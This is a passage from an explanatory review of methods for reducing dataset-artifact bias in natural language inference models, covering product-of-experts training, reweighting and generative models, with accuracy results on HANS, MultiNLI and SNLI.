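The main model learns little from the easy entailment because the bias model already predicts it correctly. It learns more from the exception, which the bias model gets wrong.

Clark and colleagues justify the formula by dividing a pair into the clue and everything else. If the two are independent once the label is known, then

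p(label | pair) ∝ p(label | everything else) × p(label | clue) / p(label).

The bias model supplies the second factor, so the main model should learn the first. The last term has no effect when the labels are equally common.

Clark and colleagues showed that the independence assumption can fail. They added an artificial clue to MultiNLI, along with a marker of whether the clue was reliable. Where the marker showed that the clue was unreliable, the main model learned to cancel out the bias model. When used without the bias model, the main model then gave the label suggested by the clue an average probability of 22.5% instead of one third. A second version of the method fixed this problem by having the main model learn how much weight to give the bias model on each pair.

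The improvements on HANS were modest. BERT's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 67.9% with product of experts, to 64.0% with the second version, and to 69.2% with a simpler method that weights each pair by 1 minus the bias model's probability for the correct label. Accuracy on MultiNLI fell by 1.3 points with product of experts and 0.7 with weighting. Results varied a lot between runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

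*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* proposed much the same approach at about the same time. Both methods require researchers to know the clue in advance. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) removes this requirement by using a weak general-purpose model as the bias model, on the assumption that it will pick up whatever shortcuts the data contain.

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports that a small model reached 89.1% accuracy on SNLI with product-of-experts training, compared with 89.3% with ordinary training. Its predictions matched those of a hypothesis-only model on 45.0% of the pairs, down from 49.85%. On 150 pairs with a negation and at least 50% overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs.

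This is weak evidence about product of experts, because Mathew's formula does not multiply probabilities. It weights each pair by roughly 1 divided by the bias model's confidence to the power of 1.5. Confidence here is the highest probability the bias model assigns to any answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The formula therefore also gives less weight to pairs on which the bias model is confidently wrong, which are the exceptions that product of experts emphasises.

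The agreement figures are also hard to interpret because Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%. If the two models' errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 54% of the pairs with an accuracy of 57.7%, or 44% with an accuracy of 45.8%. The drop in agreement to 45.0% would look like the removal of a shared bias only if the lower accuracy were correct.

### Where on the overlap scale does it help?

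Rajaee and colleagues tested product of experts with a small version of BERT as the bias model. They compared it with ordinary training and with their second stage of training on difficult pairs.

| Accuracy (%) | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.2 | 98.5 | 29.3 | 63.9 |
| BERT, product of experts | 80.0 | 71.6 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
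| BERT, difficult pairs | 82.7 | 91.8 | 55.9 | 73.9 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 87.2 | 98.5 | 48.2 | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 84.6 | 79.3 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| RoBERTa, difficult pairs | 85.6 | 88.1 | 69.7 | 78.9 |

Product of experts more than doubled BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs but lowered it by 27 points on entailed ones, so the average rose by only three points. BERT had largely stopped relying on full overlap as a sign of entailment, but it had not become much better at distinguishing entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. Clark and colleagues anticipated the drop on entailed pairs, because the main model learns little from pairs that the bias model handles well and then has to label such pairs without the bias model at test time.

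Rajaee and colleagues then sorted SNLI pairs by containment. All the methods improved accuracy on non-entailed pairs with full overlap, and product of experts improved it most. At low overlap, where BERT tends to reject true entailments, the methods did no better than ordinary training and sometimes did worse.

Nobody has established why the benefit is so narrow. One possibility, which fits Joshi and colleagues' results, is that low-overlap entailments are hard mainly because they require background knowledge, which giving less weight to easy pairs cannot supply.

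Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, built a model that cannot use the clue alone. They first measured the clue by hiding every word that the premise and hypothesis do not share. A model given only this masked text labelled 56.3% of MultiNLI correctly. The masked text contains more information than an overlap score, because it keeps the shared words and their positions.

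Their main model works backwards from the label. Given the shared words and a possible label, it estimates how probable the full sentences are. Bayes' rule turns these estimates into a probability for each label:

p(label | pair) ∝ p(full sentences | label, shared words) × p(label | shared words).

Asael and colleagues set the last factor to one third for every label, so the shared words alone cannot make one label more likely than another. The table compares this model with an ordinary one on all the MultiNLI development pairs and on the "hard" pairs that the masked-text model got wrong.

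| | All pairs | Hard pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 86.4% | 79.7% | 6.7 |
| Model that cannot use shared words alone | 63.7% | 65.6% | −1.9 |

The new model no longer does better when the overlap clue helps. But it is 14 points worse than the ordinary model even on the pairs where the clue misleads. Asael and colleagues say this is because predicting whole sentences is much harder than choosing one of three labels. When they trained such models further to choose labels directly, accuracy recovered to the ordinary model's level or slightly above, but some of the bias returned.
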